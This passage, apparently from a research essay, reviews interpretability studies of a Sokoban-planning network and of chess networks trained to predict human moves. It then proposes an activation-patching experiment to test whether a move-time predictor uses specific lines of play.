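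Researchers disagree about whether the network compares options. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it drops a blocked route for a longer one, and describe its method as a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a score for each competing plan, and found no relation between how much waiting a level needed and how many positions a standard search program examined to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

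Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later described the mechanism in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, store parts of routes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The weights between channels extend a route one square at a time. An obstacle creates negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

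This is probably close enough to count as deliberation, because routes compete and the network's pauses vary with the level. It is not evidence about human timing, since nobody seems to have compared those pauses with the time people take on the same levels.

Nobody seems to have compared the network's pauses with the time people take on the same levels, so we don't know whether the two are similar.

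### Networks trained to match people

Leela and the Sokoban network learned to play well, while clock predictors learned to match people, which can require different computations. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, reports that every Maia network predicted at least 46% of the moves of every group of players tested, and that no version of Leela or Stockfish in the comparison exceeded 46% for any group. Finding a checkmate that a beginner will miss does little to help a network predict the beginner's move or thinking time.

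Researchers have examined several networks that predict human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) used probes to look for chess concepts inside the network it introduced. *Playing Dumb* (2026) split that network's internal numbers into simpler features, matched the features to chess concepts, and changed some of them to steer the network. *Chessformer* (2026) applied a related method to two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3.

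Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a language model trained on records of chess games. A probe on the model's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 better than a probe on the same model with random weights, and the model's estimate of skill influenced its moves. Nobody had told the model to estimate skill, so training to predict people's moves can lead a model to represent something about the player, though representing what the player is considering would be a much larger step.

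*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports the result closest to planning. It found that raising Maia-3's skill setting, with the weights fixed, moved the relevant computation to later attention layers. The paper compares this with the finding by van Opheusden and colleagues that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The parallel is suggestive, but the shift doesn't show that the network looks further ahead, because it could use the later layers to weigh features of the current board more carefully without representing any reply by the opponent.

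None of these studies examines a thinking-time output, and there seems to be no published study that does.

### An experiment on the clock

The methods used on Leela could fill this gap. Dziwniel and Lu's network is convenient to study because it also keeps separate numbers for each square and calculates its predicted times from them. Allie's input is a list of moves, so researchers would first have to find where it stores information about a square.

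The experiment needs pairs of positions that differ in one detail and take people different amounts of time, like the two queen positions, which took the player 8 and 40 seconds. As in Jenner's study, researchers should drop the pairs that a much smaller predictor also gets right, since surface cues are probably enough to get those right.

They would then probe for candidate lines by trying to predict Black's reply to the queen's capture and White's next move from the numbers for each square. The correct answers should be the moves players of that strength tend to make, because the network learned from people. They would also make the usual comparisons with the bare board and with random weights.

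The next step is to disrupt a line of play inside the network and measure how the predicted response time changes. Suppose the network correctly predicts 40 seconds for the position where Black can trap the queen, and 8 seconds for the safe position. The researchers patch the square of the trapping reply with activations from the safe position. If the prediction falls to 16 seconds, the patch has removed (40 − 16) / (40 − 8) = 75% of the difference between the positions. Patching other squares should remove much less.

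This result would still fit a network that only estimates difficulty from its move probabilities, because these become more one-sided once the capture looks safe. To separate the two explanations, researchers need pairs of positions with the same move probabilities but lines of different lengths. For example, a tempting capture might fail to an immediate recapture in one position and only after three forced moves in the other, where a player needs longer to check it. If disrupting the end of the longer line shortens the predicted time without changing the move probabilities, the time depends on the line itself. Such pairs may be hard to find, because more people overlook a long refutation and the move probabilities will reflect that.

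If the network receives the players' ratings, as Allie does, the researchers could also check that the disruption matters less at beginners' ratings. They should test every layer again at each rating, since the Maia-3 result suggests that the relevant computation may move to different layers as the rating changes.

A fall in the predicted time would show that the network uses a particular line of play to predict how long people think, but not that it examines lines one after another as the player did. If the predicted time stayed the same but the preferred move changed, the network would be using the line to predict moves and something else to predict times. If neither changed, the result would be the least informative, because the researchers might have patched the wrong place.

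The experiment would probably need little computing power once a trained network was available. Cruz ran all the experiments on Leela in two days on one consumer graphics card.
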